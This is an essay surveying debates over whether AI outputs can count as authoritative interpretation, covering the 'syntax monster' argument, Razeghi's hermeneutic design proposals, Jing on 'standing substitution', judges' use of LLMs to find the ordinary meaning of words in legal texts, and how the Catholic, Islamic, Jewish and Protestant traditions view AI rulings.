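Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) argues in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* that even perfectly accurate AI judges would be objectionable. The paper's example is a "syntax monster" that predicts, word for word and without error, what a human judge would have written, using only patterns in existing texts. It rules that Tom should pay Chris ten shillings. If Tom asks on what basis, the true answer is that words like these tend to occur in documents like these. That gives Tom no reason, good or bad, why he ought to pay. The paper argues that data-driven AI systems also rest on correlations, however good they become, so their decisions would lack the kind of rationale expected in any desirable legal system.

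The monster's opinion contains every word of the human judge's opinion, including her reasons, so Tom's lawyer can still read and attack them. Ebrahimi Afrouzi would answer that those reasons did not produce the monster's ruling. But a human judge's printed reasons do not always produce her ruling either. The paper mentions that judges who have missed lunch seem to hand down harsher sentences.

The reply works well if all Tom needs is an argument he can test. It works less well if he needs somebody to hold the argument. When his lawyer demolishes the printed reasons, a judge who held them ought to change her mind, whereas the monster's ruling never depended on them. (A good enough monster would also predict the judge's change of mind, which narrows the gap.)

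Ebrahimi Afrouzi allows that the monster could replace an economist who forecasts markets, because forecasts rest on correlations anyway and nobody asks for their moral justification. Much of a synthesis needs no moral justification either. For example, no resident is owed one for the number of letters that mention parking. Deciding how to classify the 50 conditional letters is more like a ruling, because it can affect the result and the people who wrote them can ask why. So the objection still holds if the AI becomes more accurate, but only for the part of a synthesis that settles something for other people.

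### Reading from somewhere

The German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer raised a deeper doubt about whether any reader, human or otherwise, can reach a final meaning free of all context. *Human–AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI* (Razeghi, 2026) summarises his *Truth and Method*, a central work of hermeneutics (the theory of interpretation), for readers outside philosophy. A reader brings prejudgments from her language, upbringing and time, which make understanding possible but can also distort it. Gadamer calls her standpoint a horizon. She understands a text when her horizon meets the text's, in an open-ended back-and-forth of question and answer.

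Suppose the town was promised a bigger surgery in 2011 and never got one. An officer who remembers this reads "we'd welcome the homes once the surgery expands" as something close to a refusal. None of the letters mentions the 2011 promise, because everyone who lived there knows about it.

A developer could add the local newspaper's archive to the prompt, and the model might then give the same reading. Followers of Gadamer would say the model still lacks something. Razeghi cites Phillip Pinell, who argues that language models lack the grounding in the world, genuine understanding, community of discourse and historical tradition that human speakers have. Experiments could test whether this makes their readings less accurate. If the model with the archive predicted what residents say on the phone better than the officer did, its lack of a tradition would not have been a disadvantage there.

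Gadamer's account also raises a problem for the officer. If no reading is final, hers isn't either, and her memory of 2011 may lead her to hear a refusal from people who moved to the town last year. Gadamer did not oppose authority. He traced it to the recognition that another person has better judgment and insight, which is close to Raz's view. His account shows that every reading has a standpoint, so readers need to know the standpoint of a synthesis, but it doesn't show that they should always prefer their own readings.

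### Razeghi's proposals

Razeghi, a computer scientist at Harvard, turns this into advice for designers, who should treat LLM outputs as candidate readings that only accountable people can adopt. "Interpretive misplacement" is the error of treating these outputs as settled meaning when nobody has stated the frame behind them, kept the defensible alternatives or given readers a way to find the supporting passages. The half-sentence that reported forty conditional letters as support invites this error in all three ways.

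Razeghi would judge the whole exchange between person and system, using six criteria. The examples on the right apply them to the high-street consultation.

| Criterion | What it asks for | With the 500 letters |
|---|---|---|
| Part–whole integrity | Claims that are faithful to their passages, in an account that keeps exceptions and conflicts | The condition about disabled drivers reaches the headline |
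| Ambiguity sensitivity | A list of doubtful points with at least two readings of each, and a question to the user where her answer would help | "Can the council add an exemption?" |
| Plurality | Alternatives that differ in their conclusion, evidence or assumptions | 60% support the plan as drafted; up to 70% might support it with an exemption |
| Evidence discipline and traceability | A precise citation for each small claim, or a label such as "uncertain" | A link from "50 want an exemption" to those letters |
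| Limitation-signalling, also called procedural reflexivity | A critique that names checkable faults in the draft, and a revision that repairs them | The critique finds that "broadly welcomed" hides 150 opponents |
| User appropriation | Ways to contest and edit the output, and a recorded reason for any high-stakes approval | The councillor regroups the 50 letters and the log shows it |

Under these rules, a system cannot count a rewording as an alternative reading, and it must label any reading without support as a hypothesis. This should stop it from padding its answer with readings that nobody would defend.

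The main design proposal is an "artificial horizon", a written statement of the sources, assumptions and values that a system works under. It must actually govern the output, users must be able to inspect it, and any change must follow a set procedure and be recorded. For a legal assistant, it would include the jurisdiction, the period of case law, the default approach to interpretation and the treatises that count as authoritative. For the council, it might include the rules that a petition counts as one response and that conditional supporters form their own group. Users should also be able to try another horizon, compare the results and take a dispute to an identifiable person. Razeghi calls a horizon "corrupting" if the designers hide it or present it as neutral.

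For decisions that are hard to reverse, Razeghi adds a procedure called the Hermeneutic Safety Loop:

1. People and the system draw up several readings of the situation.
2. They record the assumptions and values behind each.
3. The system compares the readings against the evidence, and declines to rank them where the ranking depends on contested values.
4. They choose a reading to work with, and keep the remaining disagreement on file.
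5. A named person authorises the decision, and the log shows on what basis.

Volokh's AI staff attorney would pick the most persuasive opinion, whereas Razeghi wants developers to reward a system for matching its confidence to the evidence, so it would sometimes refuse to pick. Razeghi also lists six ways in which people and AI systems can go wrong together. The first is "overreliance drift", in which users check less and less because the outputs keep looking good. Volokh would describe much the same change as promoting the AI. Drift and promotion differ in whether somebody decided to stop checking, and on what evidence.

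The other five are also easy to imagine in a council office. In "authority laundering", an organisation presents its value choices as neutral expertise. In "interpretive collapse", everyone settles on one reading too soon. "Benchmark overfitting" means treating whatever is easy to measure as a stand-in for quality, and "value lock-in" means that early settings can no longer be revised. In "false transparency", the reader gets a great deal of explanation but nothing to contest.

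Razeghi offers a conceptual argument and no experiment, so it is unknown whether people who follow the loop read any better. The full apparatus could easily create false transparency, because a ledger with an entry for every small claim about 500 letters would run to hundreds of lines, and few councillors would open it. The parts that take the least work look the most promising. A sentence on how the system grouped the letters, and a second figure wherever the headline depends on the grouping, would have dealt with the 70% problem.

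### When every citation checks out

Readers also defer to an interpretation because others already have. A figure moves from a summary into a committee paper and then a press release, and by then it looks established. *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (Jing, 2026) examines how this happens.

Jing's central example is a historical report in which every citation is genuine, every fact passes verification and the structure is sound. Its main causal claim, however, merely repeats an earlier historian's. The report does not re-examine the contrary evidence in the primary sources or explain why that historian's generalisation fits this case. Jing does not specify the subject, but such a report might say that weavers left a valley in the 1840s because of the railway. A citation check would find nothing wrong, even though the idea came from a history of a different valley and the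 parish registers show families leaving before anyone had laid track.

If a journal or database then lists this report as an established interpretation, it treats a pass on local checks as proof of something larger, which Jing calls "standing substitution." Jing sets five necessary conditions. The pass must be genuine, since fake citations would be a plain error. The later claim must be stronger, and it must rest mainly on the pass, without new evidence or argument to match its added strength. Finally, the limits of the original check must no longer restrain what people say.

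Jing suggests testing for the last condition by putting the original limits back and seeing whether the claim has to shrink. Suppose a council announces, "Verified analysis shows 70% support," but the verification covered only whether the quotations matched the letters and the totals were right. With that limit restored, the claim shrinks considerably, to "The quotations and totals are accurate, and the 70% includes 50 people who set a condition."

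None of this is an argument against checking, which Jing regards as a necessary minimum. A check is valid within what Jing calls an "evaluation contract", meaning its materials, task, scoring, permitted inferences and conditions of failure. Jing's remedy for overreach is "delayed closure". Scholars may publish, cite and build on an interpretation straight away, but its limits, its rivals and the conditions for withdrawing it stay visible, and new evidence can really change it. Five public requirements put this into practice:

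1. State which materials and versions went into the interpretation, and whether others can get at them. With AI, this includes the search results, any cut-off in what the model could read, and the model version.
2. Record facts, system outputs and the researcher's own interpretation separately.
3. Make failure, downgrading, suspension and withdrawal real outcomes, which change the title or the abstract where necessary and not just the paragraph on limitations.
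4. Keep dated versions of the evaluation contract, and revise it openly when new material changes the question.
5. Say who made the key judgments, who explains the reasons, who can withdraw the result, and what status the system's text has.

Jing acknowledges that an interpretation could meet all five conditions and still be wrong. The argument is conceptual, like Razeghi's, and its most important condition is open to dispute, since two historians could disagree about how much new evidence a stronger claim needs. Historians also borrowed each other's causes long before there were language models, and Jing accepts that a team using AI can meet the conditions while a lone human author fails them. AI probably changes how often this failure happens, because a system can write the report on the weavers in minutes, but somebody still has to find out whether the registers are complete and what the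 gaps mean.

Jing's most useful idea for the ordinary reader is that they can defer to only part of a synthesis. The councillor can accept that the quotations are accurate, because someone checked them, without accepting the headline. A planning authority as pressed for time as Greenwich would struggle to keep dated versions of its criteria, but it could list its materials and name the people responsible on a single page.

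### Answering for a reading one cannot assess

Both Razeghi and Jing want identifiable people to answer for the result, but Jing is clear that a signature is not enough. Readers must be able to tell who made the judgment, and those people must be able to give reasons for it. Counterexamples must be able to change the judgment, there must be a way to downgrade or withdraw it, and somebody must bear the consequences. An officer who signs the two-page summary without having read the forty letters can be identified, and her career may suffer if the summary is wrong. She may also be able to withdraw the finding, but she would not know when to do so.

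Yet people often take responsibility for decisions whose grounds they cannot assess. A head teacher who closes the school hall on an engineer's advice cannot check the load calculations, and nobody blames her for that. She is responsible for choosing a qualified engineer and acting on the report, and the engineer is responsible for the calculations. Jing's conditions allow this division of responsibility as long as it is explicit.

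With an AI synthesis, nobody fills the engineer's role unless the organisation appoints someone. The vendor can say how often the software makes mistakes, but not why these forty letters count as support. An analyst who has read the letters could explain that, and reading forty letters takes an afternoon. The officer can then be responsible for relying on the summary, if she also has evidence of how the software performs on doubtful letters. Without the analyst, nobody at the council can tell a resident who calls why she was counted as a supporter, although they can tell her who signed the report.

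## Can an AI system's answer be evidence of what a law or contract means?

A judge can't reliably settle a dispute over an insurance policy by asking the parties what they meant, because each side has a reason to remember the meaning that suits it. In any case, American judges mostly apply the "ordinary meaning" rule, reading the words of a statute or contract as ordinary speakers of English would understand them. Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025) explain in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?* that the rule is central to textualism, the approach the US Supreme Court now takes in virtually every case about a statute. Most textualists treat ordinary meaning as at least partly a matter of fact. Chief Justice John Roberts once suggested during a hearing that the most useful method would probably be to poll 100 ordinary speakers.

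If meaning is partly a fact about how people use words, a judge can look for evidence of it. Dictionaries are the traditional source, though she can pick the one that supports her reading. Over the past fifteen years, dozens of judges have also used corpus linguistics, searching a large database of real texts to see how people use a word. In 2024, some Supreme Court justices referred to a survey. Some people have proposed LLMs as the next source, since they learn from far more text than any such database holds and answer in seconds.

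### Two experiments by a judge

James Snell dug a pit in a family's garden, installed a trampoline at ground level and put a wooden cap around the edge. A girl later injured her face, allegedly on the wood. Snell's insurance covered "landscaping", but his insurer said that installing a trampoline was not landscaping. Kevin Newsom, a judge on the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, spent hours on the word, by his own account, and then had a clerk ask ChatGPT for its ordinary meaning. ChatGPT defined it as changing the visible features of an area of land for aesthetic or practical purposes. When asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline was landscaping, it answered yes. Google's Bard was more equivocal.

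The court decided *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024) on another ground, because Snell had answered "no" when the insurer's application form asked whether he built playground equipment, and Alabama law makes the form part of the policy. Newsom described his experiment in a concurring opinion, so the outcome did not depend on ChatGPT. He proposed that judges consider LLMs alongside dictionaries, and described his enthusiasm as "a pretty firm 'maybe.'"

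Newsom saw five benefits in LLMs: they learn from ordinary language, they take account of context, almost anyone can afford to use them, a judge can publish her questions and the answers, and they have advantages over surveys and corpus linguistics. He also saw risks. LLMs sometimes make things up, they miss speech that never reaches the internet, and people might try to manipulate them. He doubted that they would put courts on a path to robot judges. He wrote that the best use of an LLM lies in showing how people understand a word, "not in applying a particular meaning to a particular set of facts". Yet in his second question, about the trampoline, he asked ChatGPT to apply a meaning to particular facts.

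Newsom tried again a few months later in *United States v. Deleon*. Joseph Deleon had pointed a gun at a cashier, taken the money and left, all within about a minute. Federal sentencing guidelines recommend a longer sentence if a robber "physically restrained" someone. Newsom asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini ten times each what the phrase ordinarily means. The wording varied, but he found a common core of force applied through bodily contact or some object. This matched his work with dictionaries and suggested that Deleon, who never touched the cashier, had not physically restrained her. The court's earlier decisions still required the longer sentence, so the LLMs' answers again did not affect the result. Newsom concluded that LLMs might play "a valuable auxiliary role".

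Other judges have followed Newsom, though not always to ask what words mean. In a 2025 dissent, Judge Joshua Deahl of the District of Columbia asked ChatGPT whether leaving a dog in a car for 80 minutes in 98-degree heat would harm it. In *Generative Misinterpretation*, published in January 2026, the American law professors Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein point out that this is a question about how the world works. Their paper is the fullest reply to Newsom and to the scholars he relied on.

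### The case for asking a model about a contract

Newsom drew on *Generative Interpretation* (2024), an article by the law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman. Courts have two main ways to read a disputed contract. They can keep to the document, which is cheap and fairly predictable but may miss what the parties meant, or they can hear evidence about the background, which tells them more but costs more. According to Grimmelman and colleagues, Arbel and Hoffman think an LLM could combine the advantages of both. A court could give it the whole contract and the witnesses' statements and get a very cheap reading. Parties could agree in advance on a model and a method, then check how a dispute would probably end before starting one.

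Arbel and Hoffman do not want LLMs to have the final say, and acknowledge that the techniques still need development and validation. But they claim the method is already "good enough" for many cases, given how little time and money most courts and litigants have. That standard is modest, since someone with a dispute over a few thousand dollars is unlikely to commission a survey and may get little more than a lawyer's argument and a dictionary.

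Arbel and Hoffman try four ways of getting numbers from models, rather than just reading a chatbot's prose. They ask a model to state its confidence in a reading. They check the probability the model assigns internally to a particular word. They have several models rate a proposition from 0 to 100 many times and average the ratings. And they ask the same yes-or-no question in 20 different wordings and count the answers. All four methods produce something that looks like a percentage. But a model that writes "90%" generates that figure the same way it generates any other text, and the figure may not match any probability inside the model.

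### Which filing date?

The Famiglios' prenuptial agreement measured the length of their marriage from the wedding to the date one of them filed for divorce. The wife filed, withdrew the petition and filed again several years later. Millions of dollars depended on which date counted. Arbel and Hoffman gave the clause to an OpenAI model and asked which filing counted. At the relevant point in its answer, the model gave "second" a probability of 94.72% and "first" 0.68%. They thought such figures could give courts a better sense of how likely each reading was, assuming the parties had meant to use English in its common sense.

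By the time Grimmelmann and colleagues tried to repeat the test, OpenAI had withdrawn that model, so they used its successor and kept everything else the same. The successor favoured "first" by more than 2 to 1. Neither the agreement nor the English language had changed between the two tests, so at least one of the two figures was a poor guide to what the clause means, and nothing in either result showed which one.

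The successor's most likely answer also changed with the phrasing of that answer. A figure like 94.72% is the probability that "second" comes next after the words already written, not the share of English speakers who would pick the second date. When the answer took the form "the ___ filing", "first" was twice as likely as "second". When it took the form "the date of the ___ filing", "second" was five times as likely as "first".

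Leaving other words aside, "second" gets a third of the probability in the shorter form and five sixths in the longer one. If the model uses the longer form with probability *q* and the shorter one otherwise, the overall share for "second" is (1 − *q*)/3 + 5*q*/6, or 1/3 + *q*/2. That exceeds one half whenever *q* is more than a third. The model's overall answer to a question worth millions would therefore depend on how often it writes "the date of".

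Making the model choose between two options, A and B, is not a reliable remedy. When Grimmelman and colleagues tried it, nearly every version of GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 preferred option A, whichever date A stood for. This also undermines the precaution of asking several models and trusting them when they agree, because these models agreed only in preferring the letter A.

GPT-4 and GPT-4o were less sensitive to the order of the options and often gave non-committal answers. But the share of those answers varied between about 50% and 80% depending on which spouse was called Mark and which Jennie. A judge might check an answer by reversing the options, but she would be much less likely to try changing the names.

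In another case study, Arbel and Hoffman examined whether "flood" in an insurance policy covered man-made floods, a question that arose from Hurricane Katrina. LLMs represent words and passages as long lists of numbers that work like coordinates, so researchers can calculate how close two words or passages are. Arbel and Hoffman measured how close the policy's clause was to various natural and man-made causes of flooding. The natural and man-made causes were mixed together, which they took as support for the view that a flood can be man-made.

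The calculation required choosing a reference point and a way to rescale the results. Grimmelmann and colleagues tried a reasonable alternative to each. With the new scale alone, the result was inconclusive. With the new reference point alone, the measurement failed its own quality check, which used unrelated terms. With both changes, the results separated natural from man-made causes, which supported the opposite reading. They object that the choices were in the computer code, where a judge reading the chart would never see them, but they do not say that Arbel and Hoffman chose badly.

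### Tests with more cases

A few reversals could be chance, so it matters how often answers change. Waldon and colleagues report that Thomas Lee and Jesse Egbert asked ChatGPT Newsom's trampoline question 100 times. It said yes 68 times. In 18 answers it said the work could be landscaping, but not in the traditional sense, and in the other 14 it said the work could be landscaping under certain conditions. The answers were inconsistent, but none was a flat no, and a hundred householders might well have differed more.

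Changing the wording had a larger effect. Grimmelman and colleagues ran Newsom's pair of questions 1,000 times on a version of GPT-3.5 and got yes twice as often as no. When they began with "whats landscaping mean?" instead of asking for the ordinary meaning, they got no six times as often as yes. An informal question is arguably closer to how ordinary people talk, which is what the judge wanted to learn about.

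Waldon and colleagues looked for neutral-sounding changes in wording that would reverse an answer. They used Ministral-8B, a small model that anyone can download, and fixed its random settings so that others could reproduce the results. Newsom's questions produced answers much like the ones he had received. Then they added a sentence to his trampoline question: "If not, what would you call it?" The model then said the work was not typically considered landscaping. They regard the addition as unbiased, but a survey designer might object that it hints at a no. They generated only one answer for each wording and describe the exercise as a demonstration, but it does show that a judge could tilt the result without meaning to, or a lawyer could do it on purpose.

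Arbel and Hoffman used 20 machine-written paraphrases of a question to test the effect of wording. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) reports that Jonathan Choi, another law professor, generated 2,000 for each of five of Arbel and Hoffman's scenarios and found that the models' answers varied considerably with the wording. This held across different models, training methods and ways of reading the output.

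Purushothama and colleagues propose two minimum conditions that a model must meet before anyone uses it to find ordinary meaning. Its answers should not change with the framing of the question, and they should come close to the judgments of lay readers. The researchers tested 15 models on 138 short insurance disputes, each in nine wordings. In one dispute, Steve's policy covers "car accessories", and an accident damages the GPS unit in his car. More than 1,300 Americans had already judged the same disputes for an earlier study, about 30 per dispute.

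A model gave the same answer to all nine wordings of a dispute in only nine of 2,070 cases (15 models, each tested on 138 disputes). Even with the plainest wording, three models each gave the same answer to every dispute, so their answers cannot have depended on the facts.

This first condition is strict, though. One of the nine wordings asks whether the model disagrees with the statement that John is not covered, which would confuse many people. GPT-4, by far the most consistent of the 15 models, gave the same answer to at least seven of the nine wordings in 125 of the 138 disputes. The study did not test people on all nine wordings, so it does not show how many of them would have passed. But awkward wording does not explain all of the inconsistency. Even without the four wordings that most often produced the odd answer out, models' answers were unanimous only a third of the time.

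On the second condition, the results depended heavily on the model:

| Model, on the plain yes-or-no wording | Variation in people's answers that the model accounts for | Disputes where it matches the human majority |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 60% | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (instruction-tuned) | 52% | 79% |
| Always answering "covered" | – | 61% |

The accuracy figures overstate how well the models did, because the researchers already had the human answers when they set the cut-off between yes and no. The researchers think that an error in one case out of six defeats the purpose of such a tool. One of those errors concerned Belinda, whose policy covers damage from a sudden flow of water from "an internal source". She fills her bathtub with paint to dip her sculptures in, and the tub cracks. GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage, but only 17% of people thought she was covered.

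All these results come from older models. GPT-3.5, Claude 3, GPT-4 and GPT-4o are generations behind what a judge would use now, and none of the tests covers Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. Purushothama and colleagues also chose mostly models with little training beyond the basic stages, to test the argument that training on a huge amount of text is enough. Within their study, larger models came closer to people's judgments, and the preference for option A had already faded by GPT-4. Newer models may therefore be much steadier. But the names Mark and Jennie still influenced the answers of models that had mostly stopped favouring A, so a judge who wanted to rely on a newer model would need to see it tested on questions like hers.

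### What would a steady answer measure?

If a current model's answer to the trampoline question were yes ten thousand times out of ten thousand, however the question was worded, that would close what Grimmelmann and colleagues call the reliability gap. An epistemic gap would remain, because a method can measure something consistently without measuring what the judge wants to know. They compare this to a perfectly designed survey that asks people who eat breakfast cereal how hot the surface of the sun is.

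Newsom thinks LLMs measure ordinary meaning because of their training data. On this view, ChatGPT's answer is a kind of synthesis of a vast number of uses of "landscaping". Adam Unikowsky, an appellate lawyer who has had Claude decide whole cases, thinks using LLMs this way should be about as controversial as using GPS for directions. Grimmelmann and colleagues reply that you could read the same texts aloud to a tortoise without making it an authority on English. Unlike a tortoise, an LLM writes fluently, which is good evidence that it has learned a great deal about how people use words. Grimmelmann and colleagues accept that, but want separate evidence that an LLM can report what it has learned.

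Waldon and colleagues give reasons to doubt that an AI system's answer can be evidence of what a law or contract means. A model's training texts include many statements about language, such as dictionary entries, textbooks and arguments in online forums. A model asked what "landscaping" means may imitate these statements instead of drawing on how people use the word when talking about gardens. Developers then train the model further on sample answers and on ratings of its replies, and some of this material is poor. In one public dataset, raters gave the second-highest mark for helpfulness to "Ring, Wing, King, and Stung" as a list of rhymes for "flung".

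A model's answers about language can also conflict with its use of language. Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy found that LLMs generally assign grammatical sentences a higher probability than ungrammatical ones, but their answers may contradict those probabilities when they are asked directly whether a sentence is good English. Similarly, a model might assign a very low probability to the phrase "landscaping work such as installing recreational equipment" and still answer yes to Newsom's question.

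Corpus linguistics, by comparison, lets litigants check the evidence for a word's meaning. In a Utah case, Justice Thomas Lee used it to examine whether to "discharge" a gun means to fire one shot or several in quick succession. He found 86 passages that used the word close to a term for a firearm. It meant a single shot in 27 of them and several shots in one, and the other 58 did not settle the matter. A lawyer who disagrees can read the passages and argue that Lee misread some of them or gave too little weight to the 58 unclear ones. ChatGPT's definition of "landscaping" lacks this provenance because no one can trace it back to particular uses of the word. Even if ChatGPT were right more often than Lee's method, a litigant would have less to argue with.

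Without provenance, we can judge the model only by comparing its results with something else. Christoph Engel and Richard McAdams compared GPT-3.5 with Kevin Tobia's survey of 2,800 people about statutory terms. Three of their four ways of questioning the model gave results significantly different from the survey's. Unikowsky compared Claude's decisions with the Supreme Court's. Claude decided 27 of 37 cases as the Court had, and in the other ten he often found Claude more persuasive. He may have been right, but he was then no longer using the Court as the standard, and anyone who accepts the result has to trust his judgment over the Court's.

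A survey is the better measure of ordinary meaning because the rule is about ordinary readers, but ordinary meaning is all it can test. Grimmelmann and colleagues argue that no experiment can show which reading is legally correct, because if we had an independent record of correct readings, we would not need judges to interpret anything.

### What a good opinion used to prove

Unikowsky was impressed by how well Claude argues, and Volokh would have a panel score AI judges on persuasiveness. Grimmelmann and colleagues think LLMs have made persuasiveness much less informative. A teacher could once infer from a cogent essay that the student understood the course, because it was very hard to write one otherwise. Now an LLM can write the essay. Two of the three professors have given up take-home exams for this reason.

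They say the same about judicial opinions. A convincing opinion has always been in part a "proof of work". Suppose that a judge who has worked through the statutes and precedents writes a persuasive opinion eight times out of ten, and a judge who hasn't does so once in ten. A persuasive opinion then raises the odds that the judge did the work eightfold. If an LLM lets the second judge write a persuasive opinion eight times out of ten as well, those odds don't change, and the opinion is no longer evidence that the judge did the work. Volokh's imagined AI judge could write convincingly for the side that ought to lose.

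Volokh would ask why it matters whether anybody reasoned, as long as the ruling is good. Grimmelman and colleagues answer that a ruling's authority comes from the process behind it. A valid proof is still valid if a mathematician finds it in a dream, but if a judge let her pet octopus pick the winner and then wrote a flawless opinion, nobody would accept the ruling once they found out. Juries give no reasons at all, yet people accept their verdicts because they know roughly how a jury works. Clerks have long drafted opinions for judges to sign, but a person still read the file and worked out an answer, even if it wasn't the judge.

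The argument applies less to Newsom, who published his questions and ChatGPT's replies and so wasn't pretending to reasoning that never took place. It applies fully to the planning officer's two pages, because a fluent, well-organised summary of 600 responses is no longer fair evidence that somebody has read them.

### Compared with judges and dictionaries

Proponents mainly reply that critics hold LLMs to a standard that nothing else in a courtroom meets. Newsom observes that judges rarely explain how they chose one dictionary definition over another. Arbel and Hoffman contrast the judgment of "a few dictionary editors" with an analysis of billions of texts. Unikowsky adds that dividing judicial power among so many judges makes outcomes unpredictable, and that this problem would disappear if one AI system decided everything. On this view, an LLM only has to be harder to misuse than the alternatives.

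There is evidence for part of this, and the critics cite some of it themselves. Grimmelman and colleagues mention in a footnote that in Tobia's research, dictionaries and corpus linguistics matched lay people's understanding less closely than judges did without them. They find it entirely plausible that LLMs could do better than both. Waldon and colleagues cite experiments in which people overestimated how many others shared their reading of a legal text. A judge who relies on her own sense of English is exposed to the same bias, and she might match the majority of lay readers less often than GPT-4, which did so 83% of the time. An experiment could test this by giving the same 138 disputes to judges, some with dictionaries and some with an LLM, and comparing their answers with the public's. None of these studies did that, so they show that the models they tested were unreliable, but not that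 the models were less reliable than a judge.

Even if an LLM proved better than dictionaries, a judge's choice of prompt would be harder to check than a choice of dictionary. An advocate can open the other dictionaries, but there is no end to the ways of wording a question. Newsom thought "chatbot shopping" was a smaller risk than shopping for definitions, at least if judges disclose how they did their research. Waldon and colleagues think "prompt shopping" is just as easy, and warn that software can already search for wordings that produce a chosen answer. A disclosed prompt may also not show how many others the judge tried first.

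Unikowsky's single AI system would also repeat its mistakes from court to court. If a hundred judges misjudge what ordinary people mean by "internal source", they will probably err in different directions, and appeal courts will see the disagreement. If they all ask the same model in the same words and it errs, Belinda will win or lose in every court for the same bad reason, and the courts' agreement will look like confirmation that the answer is right.

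### Letting the other side test it

Grimmelman and colleagues would allow LLM results as evidence if a party introduced them and the other side could attack them. They take trademark surveys as their model. To find out whether shoppers confuse two brands, companies commission surveys, opposing experts pick apart the questions and the sample, and the judge treats the result as one factor among several. An expert for Snell's insurer could likewise present a study of "landscaping" that stated which models she used, every wording she tried and how she counted the answers. Snell's lawyer could then ask why she had written "trampoline" and not "a pit with a retaining wall". When a judge puts the question to a chatbot in her chambers, neither side gets that chance. (Courts' own rules on judges' use of AI are a separate matter.)

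Waldon and colleagues say that whoever runs the test should also use several models and prompts, record all the settings, verify specific claims and consult experts on language. They recommend models that anyone can download, because companies change or withdraw the others. The model whose answers favoured Famiglio's second date by 139 to 1 no longer existed when its critics tried to check it, and an appeal court would not have been able to check it either.

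All this would improve the evidence but make it expensive, and it appealed to Arbel and Hoffman mainly because it was cheap. A dispute too small to justify a survey is also too small to justify two experts on prompting. For such disputes, both groups of critics suggest that the judge could instead ask an LLM for the best arguments on each side, to find readings she may have missed. She can assess those arguments herself, so she doesn't have to rely on the LLM for how people use the word "landscaping". Grimmelman and colleagues warn that if the LLM argues better for covering the trampoline than against it, she should not count that as a reason to think that the trampoline is covered.

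## Can an AI system speak for a religious tradition?

A court looking for a word's ordinary meaning can treat anyone's understanding of it as evidence, but in religious traditions it has usually mattered more who is interpreting the text. These traditions' texts fill thousands of volumes, many in languages that few believers know, so software that searches and summarises them has an obvious use. Whether anyone should accept its summary as the tradition's teaching depends on who in that tradition has the right to interpret the texts.

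In the Catholic Church, the right to speak for the tradition belongs to the magisterium, the teaching office of the pope and the bishops in communion with him. Because this authority comes from the office, a theologian's reading of a passage does not become church teaching unless the magisterium adopts it, even though she may know more about the passage than any living bishop. An AI system could do some of the theologian's work or report what the magisterium has taught. On a question the magisterium has left open, it could report only the disagreement.

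A Muslim who is unsure what Islamic law requires can ask a mufti, a jurist qualified to give an opinion called a fatwa. A fatwa guides people but does not bind them legally, as Universiti Malaysia Kelantan's *The Shariah Rulings on the Use of AI in Issuing Fatwas* explains. Sunni Islam has no counterpart to the pope, so a mufti's standing depends largely on his learning, his character and his teachers. In AboutIslam's *Can AI Be Used for Islamic Fatwas and Fiqh?* (2025), a scholar accepts AI for finding and checking information but not as an authority. Islamic knowledge passes from one reliable scholar to the next along a chain (*isnad*), and software has no place in it. This idea resembles Gadamer's view that people always read from within a tradition.

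In Judaism, a *posek*, or decisor, rules on questions of *halacha*, Jewish law. Scribe Quarterly (2025) describes one view, that his authority comes from his teachers and the skill he has shown. Under a classical rule quoted in Sefaria's *Artificial Intelligence and The Future of The Rabbinate*, an answer counts as a ruling only if it decides an actual case. A student asked only whose opinion the law follows may say what he thinks. An AI summary of rabbinic opinions resembles the student's answer, at least until someone relies on it to decide an actual case, such as whether a chicken is kosher.

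Protestants broke with Rome partly over who decides what scripture means. They generally hold that scripture itself is the highest authority and that every believer may read it, usually with the help of a pastor and a congregation. An AI system that reads the Bible for a believer therefore takes over something the tradition asks her to do herself, even though Protestantism has no teaching office for the system to replace.

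### What the official statements permit

The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note that Pope Francis approved, holds that only people can be moral agents, so the people who make decisions with AI must bear responsibility for them. Those who follow an AI system's results are accountable for the power they have delegated to it. The note accepts AI as a tool that complements human intelligence but rejects presenting it as a person, and warns that people who look to it for ultimate meaning risk idolatry. The passages on AI and God do not discuss chatbots that answer questions about doctrine, so they offer Catholic developers general principles but no ruling on such chatbots.

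Francis's successor, Leo XIV, was more specific in February 2026, when he told priests in Rome to resist the temptation to prepare homilies with AI. He said that a true homily shares faith and that AI "will never be able to share faith", according to National Catholic Reporter's *Pope Leo tells priests not to use AI to write homilies*. This objection would apply even if AI wrote better homilies. Leo's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), is about AI and human dignity. The day after signing it, he set up an AI commission of seven Vatican institutions, according to a commentary also called *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026).

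Islamic bodies have addressed the question more directly. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025) permits AI in general under six conditions, including a lawful purpose and transparency, but does not mention fatwas. Egypt's state fatwa authority, Dar Al-Ifta, rules in *Using AI applications to obtain fatwas* that Muslims may not rely on AI applications for a fatwa. In January 2026, it also ruled against relying "independently or entirely" on AI to interpret the Quran, according to Aaj News' *Egypt’s Fatwa Authority rules AI-based Quran interpretation impermissible* (2026). That wording seems to allow readers to use AI alongside a recognised commentary.

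These rulings address people with questions, while muftis have more freedom. *Utilizing Artificial Intelligence in Issuing Fatwas* (al-Sharif, 2026), on the website of Jordan's fatwa department, allows muftis to use AI to collect jurists' opinions, index the evidence and help define exactly what the jurists disagree about. Al-Sharif writes that a mufti must not delegate the fatwa to a machine or pass on a ruling whose context and effects he does not understand. The mufti should review everything the system produces and tell the questioner that the fatwa is a product of human reasoning. For major new problems, which have few precedents, he should use AI only to understand the facts.

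Fatwa authorities also want their own AI tools. Delegations from more than 80 countries met in Cairo in August 2025. Their recommendations, published by Egypt's Dar Al-Ifta in *Egypt’s Grand Mufti Announces the Recommendations of the 10th International Fatwa Conference* (2025), include developing AI for fatwa work and warning the public about unreviewed AI answers. Singapore's Islamic council, MUIS, already separates fatwa research from the authority to issue fatwas. Its *About Fatwa Lab* divides the process into four stages: conceiving the problem, fitting it to legal categories, reaching a ruling and issuing the fatwa. The lab works on the first three, but only the Fatwa Committee can issue a fatwa. An AI system could in principle help with the first three stages without having the authority to issue a fatwa.

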